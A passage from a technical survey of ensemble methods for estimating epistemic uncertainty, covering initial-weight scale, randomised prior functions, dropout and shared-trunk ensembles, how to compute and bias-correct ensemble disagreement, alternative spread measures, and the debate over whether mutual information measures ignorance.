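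The theorem also can't guarantee that the two parts add up to the right value for the networks in the experiments, because those networks didn't meet its conditions. If the data single out one best set of parameters and training nearly reaches it, the seed hardly matters and almost the whole estimate should come from resampling, but the experiments found the opposite.

### The scale of the initial weights

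Theorem 6 of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* covers a case in which the right value is known. A linear model predicts xᵀw, where the input x and the weight vector w each have d components. There are fewer training examples than weights, and the labels contain no noise. Each member starts from random weights with variance α² and descends the gradient of the squared error until it fits every example exactly.

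The gradient only ever changes the weights in directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions, a member keeps its initial weights for good. The variance of the members' predictions for a new input x* is therefore

α² ‖P x*‖²,

where P x* is the part of x* perpendicular to every training input. A Bayesian learner whose prior gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of τ² would have a posterior variance of τ² ‖P x*‖². The geometric factor is the same, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

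For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on a single input, (1, 0), with the label 3. Training sets the first weight to 3 and leaves the second, w₂, at its random initial value, which has variance α². For the input (1, 2), each member predicts 3 + 2w₂, so the variance across members is 4α². If the prior variance of w₂ is 1, the correct predictive variance is 4. Initializing with α = 1 gives 4, but α = 0.1 gives 0.04, even though the training data and the fit to it are the same.

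The paper tested the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members. It tried 11 values of α between about 0.03 and 10, a range over which the predicted variance changes by a factor of 100,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. The formula's median relative error was 1.9 per cent. The ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian value only when α equalled τ.

This doesn't contradict Jain and Bates, whose experiments show where the disagreement comes from but never compare its size with a posterior. If their comparison is applied to the linear model, reweighting the examples has no effect, because a model that fits every example exactly has zero loss under any positive weights. The resampling part is therefore zero, and an ordinary ensemble matches the seed part perfectly. The linear ensemble would show an extreme version of the pattern in their networks, and its variance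 could still be a hundred times too small. Repeating their experiments with several initial scales would show how far the problem extends to real networks.

The theorem covers only the variance of a numerical prediction, not disagreement over labels, and it assumes noiseless data and training without a penalty on large weights. When these assumptions hold, the variance is wrong by the same factor for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, which is enough for choosing what to label next.

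### Randomised prior functions

Both seeds and resampling lack a prior, as the coin that landed heads ten times shows. If the learner adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data before reweighting, the spread of the members matches the posterior exactly, and the disagreement is 0.035 nats instead of zero. The two imaginary tosses act as a prior, so the ensemble still allows for the possibility of tails, which the data haven't ruled out.

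Osband and colleagues do something similar for neural networks. Each member's output is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one trainable and one frozen at its random initial weights. The algorithm perturbs the data separately for each member, by resampling or by adding noise to the labels, and trains the first network so that the sum fits the perturbed data. The trainable network compensates for the frozen one where data are plentiful, so the members agree there, but the frozen networks can keep their predictions different elsewhere.

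For linear models with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, they prove that a version of this method produces exact posterior samples. If the noise has variance σ² and the prior has variance λ, each member minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ̃ − θ‖²,

where ỹᵢ is a label with fresh noise added and θ̃ is the member's own draw from the prior. With a single parameter, one example at x = 1 and both variances equal to 1, the solution is the midpoint between ỹ and θ̃. Its variance is 0.5, which is the correct posterior variance. If every member used the same θ̃, the variance would be only 0.25, and with no data at all it would be zero instead of 1.

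The formula pulls each member's weights towards a draw from the prior. Anchored ensembles use this method, and *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes them as a remedy for members that are too alike. Adding a frozen function is equivalent in the linear case, but Osband and colleagues found that it worked significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that a prior is easier to express through a network's few outputs than through its many weights. The frozen function also separates the prior from the initial weights, which affect how well the network trains.

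He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks with extremely wide layers. Training such a network with squared error is almost like training a linear model, so the distribution of the trained members can be calculated. For ordinary ensembles, this distribution isn't a posterior, because training can change the network's output through any layer, but the random starting functions have only the variance from the final layer. Unlike in the linear model discussed earlier, this variance is too small by a factor that differs between inputs, so no choice of scale corrects it.

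Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member supplies the missing variance. The function is the gradient of the network's output at the start of training, multiplied by a second set of random weights with those of the final layer set to zero. In the limit of infinite width, each trained member is then an exact posterior sample, but only for squared error, not for the log loss that classifiers normally use. The method adds negligible computation.

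The weakness of all these methods is that someone has to choose the prior. If the frozen networks' outputs are too small, or vary too little between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the members will agree where they shouldn't. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), adding prior functions was crucial for improving on plain ensembles at joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several labels together. But those functions came from the same process that generated the data, an advantage that isn't available in real problems.

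### Members from a single trained network

Dropout at prediction time needs only one trained network, and each member is a pass through it with different units switched off. The members share one dataset, one training seed and one set of weights, so they can't show what another training run would have learned.

The spread of dropout predictions can also fail to reflect the amount of data. Osband and colleagues prove that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss per example, which is the same for seven heads in ten tosses as for 700 in 1,000. Dropout therefore gives the same spread in both cases, while the mutual information under the Bayesian posterior falls from 0.040 to about 0.0005 nats. They call this lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but it shows that nothing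 in the method makes the spread shrink as evidence accumulates.

Some versions of dropout learn the dropout rate during training. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared one of these with a deep ensemble at predicting the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. (Their training objective averages the error over examples and adds a penalty of fixed weight, so copying the data wouldn't change it either.) The training cars were all fastbacks, but the test sets included notchbacks and estates. The outputs are numerical, so they measured spread with the standard deviation.

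| | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 5 |
| Predictions per car | 20 | 5 |
| Errors inside the 95 per cent interval, fastbacks | 51% | 68% |
| Rank correlation of spread and error, fastbacks | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Telling notchbacks from fastbacks (0.5 is chance) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Telling estates from fastbacks (0.5 is chance) | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The ensemble and dropout both gave much too narrow intervals. Noise can't be the reason, because the simulations that supplied the data are deterministic. Within a single car, dropout was as good as the ensemble at locating the larger errors. The ensemble was clearly better at recognising estates, but neither method could recognise notchbacks. Even on estates, the ensemble's standard deviation grew by only 11 per cent, while the error in pressure grew by 35 per cent.

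The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance equal to the inverse curvature of the training objective at those weights. Weights that the data constrain tightly have high curvature and vary little between samples. Unlike the spread from dropout, this spread shrinks with more data. The full curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, about 200 trillion for the language model in the AG News task, so practical versions simplify the matrix or apply the approximation only to the last layers.

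It misses any solution other than the one that training found. Suppose two solutions are equally plausible given the data, and one gives a probability of 0.9 that "kichwa" means "head" while the other gives 0.1. If training finds the first, every sample gives a probability near 0.9, and the disagreement is close to zero instead of the 0.368 nats between the two solutions.

Jain and Bates tried a related shortcut that also relies on curvature. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and imitated 100 bootstrap models with influence functions, which estimate how the network's parameters would change if the training examples were weighted differently. The uncertainty estimates were about a tenth the size of those from dropout, although the two were correlated. Jain and Bates suspect the shortcut's estimates are low because a single trained network contains none of the variation between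 seeds. They had no exact posterior for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which estimates were more accurate.

### Separate heads on a shared trunk

Members can also share most of their layers (the trunk) and differ only in the small output networks on top (the heads). If the trunk discards some feature of the input, no head can use it, so that feature can't make the heads' predictions differ.

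Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator predicts the robot's next state, then feeds that prediction back in to predict further ahead. Its five ensemble members are heads on a shared trunk, so 89 per cent of each member's parameters are the same in all five. Singh compared this design with five complete networks trained from different seeds. He measured overconfidence as the average error divided by the standard deviation of the members' predictions. This ratio would be 0.80 if the spread had the right size and the errors were normally distributed.

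| Steps ahead | Error ÷ spread, shared trunk | Error ÷ spread, independent members | Change in spread with independent members | Change in error with independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.56 times larger | 3% larger |
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 1.65 times larger | 1.23 times smaller |
| 368 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 1.49 times larger | 1.70 times smaller |

At 100 steps, independent members were half as overconfident as heads sharing a trunk, but their average error was still 5.2 times their spread. Only part of this improvement comes from greater disagreement, since five complete networks also predict better than five heads. These figures come from four test trajectories, and a repeat on 20 found that overconfidence fell by a factor of 1.8. The independent members also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and a comparison at equal size was too small to confirm the improvement.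 Sharing the trunk is therefore a likely cause of the difference, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

Much of the remaining overconfidence arose because the simulator fed the same average prediction back to every member at each step, so the members never followed different paths. With independent networks, only 15 per cent of the true values at 100 steps lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 per cent expected under good calibration. When each network continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 60 per cent. For the heads on a shared trunk, the same change raised it from 8 to 46 per cent.

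Sharing weights doesn't always make members so alike. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same large weight matrices, but each rescales them with its own small vectors. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that the starting values of these vectors were crucial for diversity. Members were almost as diverse as those of a standard ensemble when the values were random signs, +1 or −1, but less diverse when they were random numbers close to 1, which made all members start as nearly the same network.

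Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model has a similar effect to sharing a trunk, and so does branching several language models late in one training run. In two of the four tasks in Jain and Bates's experiments, the members had such a common origin. The skin-lesion members all received the same 2,048 numbers for each image, and the news members all started from the same language model, with only the final layer initialised at random. Different pretraining might have changed the predictions, but neither the seed part nor the resampling part includes this variation.

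## Computing the estimate from a few members

However the members were made, the same short calculation turns their predictions into a disagreement. For each input:

1. Run every member and convert its outputs into probabilities that sum to 1.
2. Average these probabilities label by label to get the pooled prediction.
3. Compute the entropy of the pooled prediction.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's prediction and average the results.
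5. Subtract this average from the pooled entropy.

The second step must average the members' probabilities, not their logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). Suppose two members give "head" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. The pooled prediction is 0.745, with an entropy of 0.568 nats. The members' entropies average 0.375, so the divergence is 0.193. Averaging the logits instead gives a prediction of 0.909, with an entropy of 0.306. Subtracting 0.375 from that gives −0.069 nats, but a divergence cannot be negative.

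Correct code can also return slightly negative values. When the members nearly agree, the last step subtracts two almost equal numbers, and rounding errors can be larger than the difference. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, which is as large as the members' disagreement about a coin after 1,000 tosses. It is safer to compute the entropies in 64-bit arithmetic and set any tiny negative result to zero. For very close predictions, the variance approximation, ½ Σ Var[p(y)] / p̄(y), avoids this subtraction. Labels with zero probability contribute nothing to the entropy, so the code should skip them instead of taking their logarithm.

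### The effect of temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant T. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. *JUCAL* distinguishes scaling each member before averaging from scaling the pooled prediction afterwards. The first option changes the disagreement:

| "Head" probabilities at T = 1 | Disagreement | "Head" probabilities at T = 2 | Disagreement |
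|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.131 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.969 and 0.909 | 0.008 |

In the first row, scaling before averaging raises the mean member entropy by 0.237 nats and lowers the disagreement by the same amount, because the pooled prediction stays at 0.5. *JUCAL* describes this scaling as mainly an adjustment of aleatoric uncertainty, but here it changes the disagreement just as much. The last two rows swap ranks, so changing the temperature can also change which inputs look most uncertain. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore unreliable at another.

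Some ensembles fit a separate temperature for each member. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* compares this with fitting a single shared temperature. Separate temperatures can create disagreement by themselves. If two members predict 0.9 and only one gets a temperature of 2, their predictions become 0.9 and 0.75, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.020 nats.

Scaling the pooled prediction does not change the members' predictions. The disagreement should still be computed from the unscaled predictions, because subtracting the original member entropies from the entropy of a rescaled pool does not give a divergence.

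### Why small ensembles underestimate

Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on a "head" probability of 0.9 and half on 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. An ensemble of two independent posterior samples gets one of each only half the time. Otherwise both members make the same prediction and the disagreement is zero, so the average over many such ensembles is 0.184 nats. Larger ensembles come closer:

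| Members | Average disagreement | Chance that all members predict the same | Average after multiplying by M/(M − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.184 | 1 in 2 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 1 in 16 | 0.374 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 1 in 512 | 0.372 |

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give an exact formula for the shortfall. Let p̄ be the mean prediction under the whole posterior and p̄_M the average of M independent samples. The mean member entropy is right on average, so the error comes only from the entropy of the pooled prediction:

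true value − average estimate = H(p̄) − E[H(p̄_M)] = E[KL(p̄_M‖p̄)].

With two members, the pooled prediction is 0.9 or 0.1 half the time, and its KL divergence from 0.5 is 0.368 nats. The other half of the time it is 0.5, so the divergence is zero. The average shortfall is therefore 0.184 nats, as in the table.

A simple correction follows when the predictions are close together. The KL divergence is then about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by p̄(y). An average of M independent samples has a variance of Var[p(y)]/M, so

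E[KL(p̄_M‖p̄)] ≈ (1/M) × ½ Σ Var[p(y)] / p̄(y) ≈ (true value)/M.

The average estimate is thus about (M − 1)/M of the true value, and multiplying by M/(M − 1) roughly removes the bias. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply this factor to their measures of spread, which doubles the values for pairs of models. The argument requires ensemble members to be independent samples from one distribution, and they acknowledge that theirs generally are not.

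The correction factor compensates for having few members, but not for correlation between them. If the members' predictions have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their expected variance after the correction is only a tenth of the true variance, however many members there are.

The correction can also fail when predictions are far apart. If two members each assign probability 1 to a different label, their divergence is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two labels, and doubling it gives an impossible 1.386. With many labels, the corrected value can be much too low. If the posterior is spread evenly over 1,000 hypotheses, each assigning probability 1 to a different label, the mutual information is 6.908 nats. Five members sampled from this posterior almost always predict five different labels, which gives a divergence of 1.609 nats, and the correction raises this only to 2.012.

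Christensen and colleagues note that no single factor is right for every set of predictions. They use the jackknife, which recomputes the disagreement with each member left out in turn:

corrected value = M × (disagreement of all members) − (M − 1) × (average disagreement with one member left out).

This method requires no further predictions. With five members in the 0.9 and 0.1 example, its estimate also averages 0.374 nats. On two image datasets, the method made the average disagreement nearly constant as the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer members than labels. In the example with 1,000 labels, it gives about 2.50 nats, which is still far too low.

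Neither correction can recover a hypothesis that no member represents. If the posterior puts 95 per cent of its weight on a probability of 0.1 and 5 per cent on 0.9, the mutual information is 0.080 nats. But 77 per cent of five-member ensembles contain only the first hypothesis, and both corrections leave their disagreement at zero.

Christensen and colleagues also found that small ensembles can't produce some combinations of disagreement and member entropy. With two labels and five members that are each certain of one label, the smallest nonzero disagreement is 0.500 nats, which occurs when one member differs from the other four. A smaller positive disagreement is possible only if at least one member's prediction is uncertain. Their boundary for this case implies that when the pooled entropy is below about 0.26 nats, the disagreement is always smaller than the mean member entropy. They prove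 the boundary for two labels and conjecture it for more. A low ratio of disagreement to pooled entropy on confident predictions may therefore partly reflect the number of members.

If all inputs go through the same ensemble, multiplying their divergences by M/(M − 1) doesn't change their ranking, so the correction is unnecessary for choosing what to label next. It is useful for comparing ensembles of different sizes or estimating the mutual information itself.

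### Other measures of spread

Several other formulas use the same predictions. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, they give quite different values:

| Measure | Formula | Value | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m) | 0.368 | The smaller of ln K and ln M |
| Expected pairwise KL | (1/M²) Σ Σ KL(p_i‖p_j) | 0.879 | None |
| Expected pairwise Jensen-Shannon | (1/M²) Σ Σ JS(p_i, p_j) | 0.184 | ln 2 |
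| Summed variance | Σ Var[p(y)] | 0.320 | (K − 1)/K |
| Geometric spread | −ln Σ exp[(1/M) Σ ln p_m(y)] | 0.511 | None |

**Expected pairwise KL** compares the members with each other instead of with their average. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, prefer it because the pooled prediction may not match any plausible model. In the example, one hypothesis says 0.9 and the other 0.1, but none says 0.5. The measure equals the disagreement plus the average KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the pooled prediction to each member:

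(1/M²) Σ Σ KL(p_i‖p_j) = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m‖p̄) + (1/M) Σ KL(p̄‖p_m).

In the example, this is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879 nats. Since the last term is never negative, pairwise KL is an upper bound on the disagreement and, over a full posterior, on the mutual information.

If one member is right and nobody knows which, disagreement is the expected extra log loss from using the pooled prediction, while pairwise KL is the expected extra log loss from using a member picked at random. A user who acts on the pooled prediction therefore has a reason to prefer disagreement.

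The main practical weakness of pairwise KL is that a single extreme prediction can dominate the score. Pairwise KL becomes infinite if one member gives a label zero probability and another does not. Even without zeros, members at 0.999999 and 0.000001 have a pairwise KL of 6.9 nats, while their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.693.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) averages only over pairs of different members, dividing by M(M − 1) instead of M². This doubles the value for two members, to 1.758 nats in the example. If the members are sampled independently from the posterior, this version is unbiased, because each pair is two independent draws. For pairwise KL, multiplying the M² average by M/(M − 1) therefore removes the bias exactly.

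The paper also objects that the cost grows with the square of the number of members. That is true of a direct calculation, but the sum can be rearranged as

Σ [average of p_m(y) ln p_m(y) − p̄(y) × average of ln p_m(y)], summed over the labels y,

which takes time proportional to M, like the disagreement. Averaging Jensen-Shannon divergences over pairs has no such shortcut, because every pair has its own midpoint. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the Jensen-Shannon version as more stable than pairwise KL but less sensitive.

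**Summed variance** measures the same spread in terms of squared error. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses it for an ensemble that forecasts the El Niño climate cycle. Summed variance equals the members' average Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, minus the pooled prediction's Brier score. In the example, whichever label occurs, the members' average is 0.82 and the pooled prediction's score is 0.50, so the summed variance is 0.32.

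Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show how far this measure can differ from disagreement. For two labels, let Var be the variance of the "head" probability. If every member's probability lies between ε and 1 − ε, then

2 Var ≤ disagreement ≤ Var / [2ε(1 − ε)].

The left side is the summed variance. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, the bounds are 0.320 and 0.889 nats. The upper bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the two measures can differ most when some predictions are nearly certain. Alamri and colleagues argue that the loss function should determine which measure to use, with log loss leading to disagreement and squared error to variance.

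**Geometric spread** uses a geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each label, takes the M-th root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is equivalent to averaging the logits. The spread is the average KL divergence from this geometric average to the members. If two members give one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the root is 0.3 for each label, so the roots sum to 0.6 and the spread is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues favour this measure because it equals how much geometric pooling reduces the members' average log loss, whichever label occurs. But it is infinite if every label gets zero probability from at least one member.

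### Which measure works best in practice

In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues compared pairwise KL with disagreement, using networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each score separated ordinary test images from two harder collections. ImageNet-O contains objects from none of the training classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The table gives the probability that a random image from the harder collection scores higher than a random ordinary one, so chance gives 0.5.

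| Source of members | ImageNet-O, disagreement | ImageNet-O, pairwise KL | ImageNet-A, disagreement | ImageNet-A, pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior sampling | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Dropout | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Separate last layers | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Different pretrained networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Pairwise KL helped most when the members shared nearly all their layers. When the members were different pretrained networks, it made almost no difference on ImageNet-O and was slightly worse on ImageNet-A. Using separate networks improved the results more than switching to pairwise KL did.

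*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines nine measures of total uncertainty by combining three choices of predictor with three stand-ins for the unknown true model. The predictor can be one fixed member, the pooled prediction or a member picked at random, and the stand-in can be a single model, the pooled prediction or all the members in turn. Each measure splits into an aleatoric part, the predictor's entropy, and an epistemic part, a KL divergence. Disagreement and pairwise KL are two of the epistemic parts.

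Most of the tests used ensembles of ten networks trained on four image datasets. In one test, the classifier could decline to answer on up to half of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and its accuracy was averaged over the different proportions of images it answered. When the pooled prediction gave the answers, ranking by its entropy gave an average accuracy of 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.1 for disagreement and 89.8 for pairwise KL. When one fixed member gave the answers, ranking by the average KL divergence from that member to the others gave 88.2 per cent, compared with 88.1 for disagreement. The measure should therefore suit the model that gives the answers, although these differences are small.

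Epistemic measures did less well on out-of-distribution inputs. An epistemic measure came first in only one of the 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and total and aleatoric measures did better on average. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the datasets contained little noise, so high entropy was itself a good sign of an unfamiliar image. With artificially corrupted photographs, epistemic measures did better at intermediate levels of corruption, but not at the highest level.

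They also tested the measures as ways to choose which images to label, using five small networks. On handwritten digits, they began with 20 labels and added five at a time. Disagreement was the best epistemic measure, but the entropy of the pooled prediction did equally well, and pairwise KL was among the worst. Random choice beat every measure until there were about 100 labels. On pictures of clothing, they began with 1,000 labels, and all the epistemic measures did worse than pooled entropy and mean member entropy. Random choice was about as good as the epistemic measures at first and slightly better after about 1,500 labels.

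Christensen and colleagues' 2026 experiments gave similar results. They withheld three of the ten classes in each dataset and tested whether the ensembles' scores could identify those classes as unfamiliar. Mean member entropy often did this better than disagreement. These tests only check how well a score ranks inputs for a task, so they don't show which formula estimates epistemic uncertainty most accurately. They do show that disagreement shouldn't be the default score for every task, and that pooled entropy is a necessary baseline.

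No formula in the table can detect epistemic uncertainty when the members make the same predictions. If every member gives "head" a probability of 0.5, all five measures are zero, and neither a shared temperature nor a correction for ensemble size changes that. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) trained ensembles of 100 last layers on a shared network, and in some experiments long training reduced the variance among the members almost to zero. Their method lowers the probability of labels on which members differ, so it then gave the same results as the standard measures. That match can reveal that the members have become alike, but it can't restore the missing uncertainty.

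Adding members doesn't help either if they all learn the same hedged prediction, as in the hidden-bit problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the members' disagreement in that problem approaches zero for every ensemble size.

### Numerical predictions and text

For a numerical target, each member usually predicts a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The variance of the pooled prediction is then the average of the members' variances, usually read as aleatoric, plus the variance of their means, usually read as epistemic. If two members predict 10 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 1 square metre, the variance of the means is 4 square metres and the total is 5.

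These values depend on the units. In centimetres, the variance of the means would be 40,000. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues point out in *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) that this matters in tasks such as estimating distances from photographs, where the scale of the predictions varies widely. Mutual information doesn't depend on the units, but it has no simple formula for an ensemble of normal distributions, because their average is generally not normal.

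Pairwise KL has a simple formula, and for the two members above it is 4 nats. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* describes an upper bound on mutual information based on the total variance. When the members have the same variance, the bound is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by that shared variance, or ½ ln 5 = 0.805 nats here. With two members, mutual information cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so neither figure is a good substitute for it when the predictions are far apart. Sampling from the pooled distribution gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation.

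Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the members use the same vocabulary, the procedure for labels works at each position in a fixed text, and the results can be averaged over positions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure ensemble spread this way.

Summing the Jensen-Shannon divergences at each position can overstate the divergence over a whole sequence. Suppose one member gives "head" a probability of 0.9 at each of two positions, and the other gives it 0.1. The divergence is 0.368 nats at each position, for a sum of 0.736. But the first token already provides evidence about which member produced the sequence, so the second adds only 0.146 nats, and the divergence over the whole sequence is 0.514.

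Longer answers have too many possible wordings to list, so we have to estimate the members' disagreement from samples. Different wordings can also have the same meaning, so members may disagree about the tokens but not about the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a method that samples several answers from a model, groups those that imply each other and computes the entropy over the groups. With an ensemble, we could sort every member's answers into a shared set of groups, and the usual formula would then measure disagreement about meaning.

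## What a high or low value means when the members are sound

Suppose the model class contains the truth, every ensemble member is an exact posterior sample, and there are enough members to make the averages exact. The Jensen-Shannon divergence among the members then equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Even under these assumptions, researchers dispute whether a high value means that the learner is ignorant.

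### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They compare several beliefs that a learner could hold about a coin of unknown bias, including these four:

| Belief about the probability of heads | Entropy of mean prediction | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
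| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, all values equally likely | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, all values equally likely | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |

(For the last belief they print a mutual information of 0.08 bits, or 0.055 nats, but the formula gives 0.043 bits, or 0.030 nats.)

Statisticians often represent complete ignorance of a coin's bias by treating every value as equally likely. The mutual information under this uniform belief is 0.193 nats (0.28 bits), little more than a quarter of the maximum. The maximum, 0.693 nats or one bit, occurs when a learner has ruled out every coin except one with two heads and one with two tails, even though that learner surely knows more about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "arguably more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

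They support this with a list of properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. It should never be negative, for example, and it should be zero when the learner is certain of the label probabilities. Mutual information has both of these properties but lacks two others:

- **The uniform belief should have the highest score.** The split between two heads and two tails scores higher.
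- **Shifting a belief without changing its shape should not change its score.** The last two beliefs in the table are equally wide but score 0.027 and 0.030 nats. The effect is much larger near certainty, as with the members at 0.01 and 0.11.

The paper also wrongly claims that mutual information breaks the rule that the score must rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Spreading a belief this way leaves the mean prediction unchanged and lowers the mean member entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information always rises.

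The rule about spread conflicts with the demand that the uniform belief score highest. If we replace each possible bias p in the uniform belief with a two-headed coin (with probability p) or a two-tailed coin (with probability 1 − p), the mean stays at 0.5 and we get the split belief. The split belief is therefore a more spread-out version of the uniform one, and any measure that obeys the strict rule about spread must score it higher. Summed variance, which is unaffected by shifts, also does this, giving the split belief 0.5 and the uniform belief 0.167.

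The dispute involves two different things that a learner might lack. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), research on credal sets, which represent beliefs as sets of probability distributions, separates conflict, the randomness of the outcome, from non-specificity, its term for epistemic uncertainty. A measure of how many biases remain possible would give the uniform belief the top score. But it would also score a belief spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51 above the split belief, even though the biases in that range make almost the same prediction.

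### What one label would teach

The best defence of mutual information is that it measures something narrower than epistemic uncertainty, which is how much information the learner should expect to gain from one label. Wimmer and colleagues agree that its values are "clearly correct and meaningful" as measures of information.

If a coin has either two heads or two tails, the first toss reveals which, and later tosses add nothing. If every bias is equally likely, the first toss provides 0.193 nats of information about the bias, the second provides 0.137 on average and the third 0.106. Seven tosses provide 0.716 nats, which is more than any number of tosses can provide about the first coin, and the total keeps growing without limit. A learner that can toss only one of these coins will therefore learn more from the coin with two identical faces, which has the higher score, if it gets one toss,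 but more from the other coin if it gets seven. Mutual information measures how much the next label is expected to reveal, while ignorance, as Wimmer and colleagues use the word, is closer to how much remains to be learned.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats mutual information as an estimate of two unknown quantities: how far the entropy of the prediction would fall given unlimited data, and how much the learner would learn about the parameters from the next real label.

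The uniform belief shows how different the two can be. If the coin is actually fair, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy of the prediction at 0.693 nats, so the long-run drop is zero. If it has two heads, the drop is 0.693 nats. The score of 0.193 nats is the average drop over all the biases the learner considers possible, and it can be far off for any particular coin. But the next toss lowers the entropy of the learner's belief about the bias by 0.193 nats whichever side lands up, so the score is a correct estimate of short-run learning for every coin.

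Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with simple models trained on 1 to 1,000 examples. Mutual information was a better estimate of short-run learning about parameters than of the long-run drop in predictive entropy, and both errors shrank as the data grew. They don't claim that this holds everywhere, but it could explain why choosing inputs by mutual information gave more accurate models in their active-learning experiments, even though the entropy of the mean prediction was the better estimate of the long-run drop. In active learning, labels are added only one or a few at a time, so short-run gains matter more.

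The mean member entropy is also only an average over what the learner considers possible. Under the uniform belief it is 0.5 nats, while the coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1 and 100 per cent of two image datasets. In three of the four cases, the mean member entropy started high and fell as the data increased, although they had expected it to rise towards its true value.

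An exact Bayesian learner facing problems drawn from its own prior would show neither trend on average. For coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected mean member entropy stays at 0.5 nats however many tosses the learner sees. A steady fall in this entropy suggests that the models initially expected noisier labels than the datasets contained. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that, in these results, treating all of the prediction's entropy as reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

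### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather replace the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic than repair it. They start with a decision and a loss function that measures how bad each action is under each outcome. A learner's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss it can achieve, judged by its own beliefs. This is the entropy when the task is to state probabilities under log loss, and the variance when the task is to give a single number under squared error.

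The choice of loss can reverse the order of two inputs. The table shows how much a learner should expect to save by finding out which of two equally credible members is right:

| Members' probabilities of heads | Saving in log loss | Saving in Brier score | Fewer wrong guesses per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.11 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.1 |

Finding out which member is right reduces expected log loss more for the first pair than for the second. But with the first pair, it doesn't help someone who only has to name the more likely side, since both members give tails the higher probability. With the second pair, it lowers the chance of a wrong guess from 0.5 to 0.4.

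This approach also makes reducibility precise. Let h(pₙ) be the uncertainty of the prediction after n examples. The reduction to expect from m more examples is

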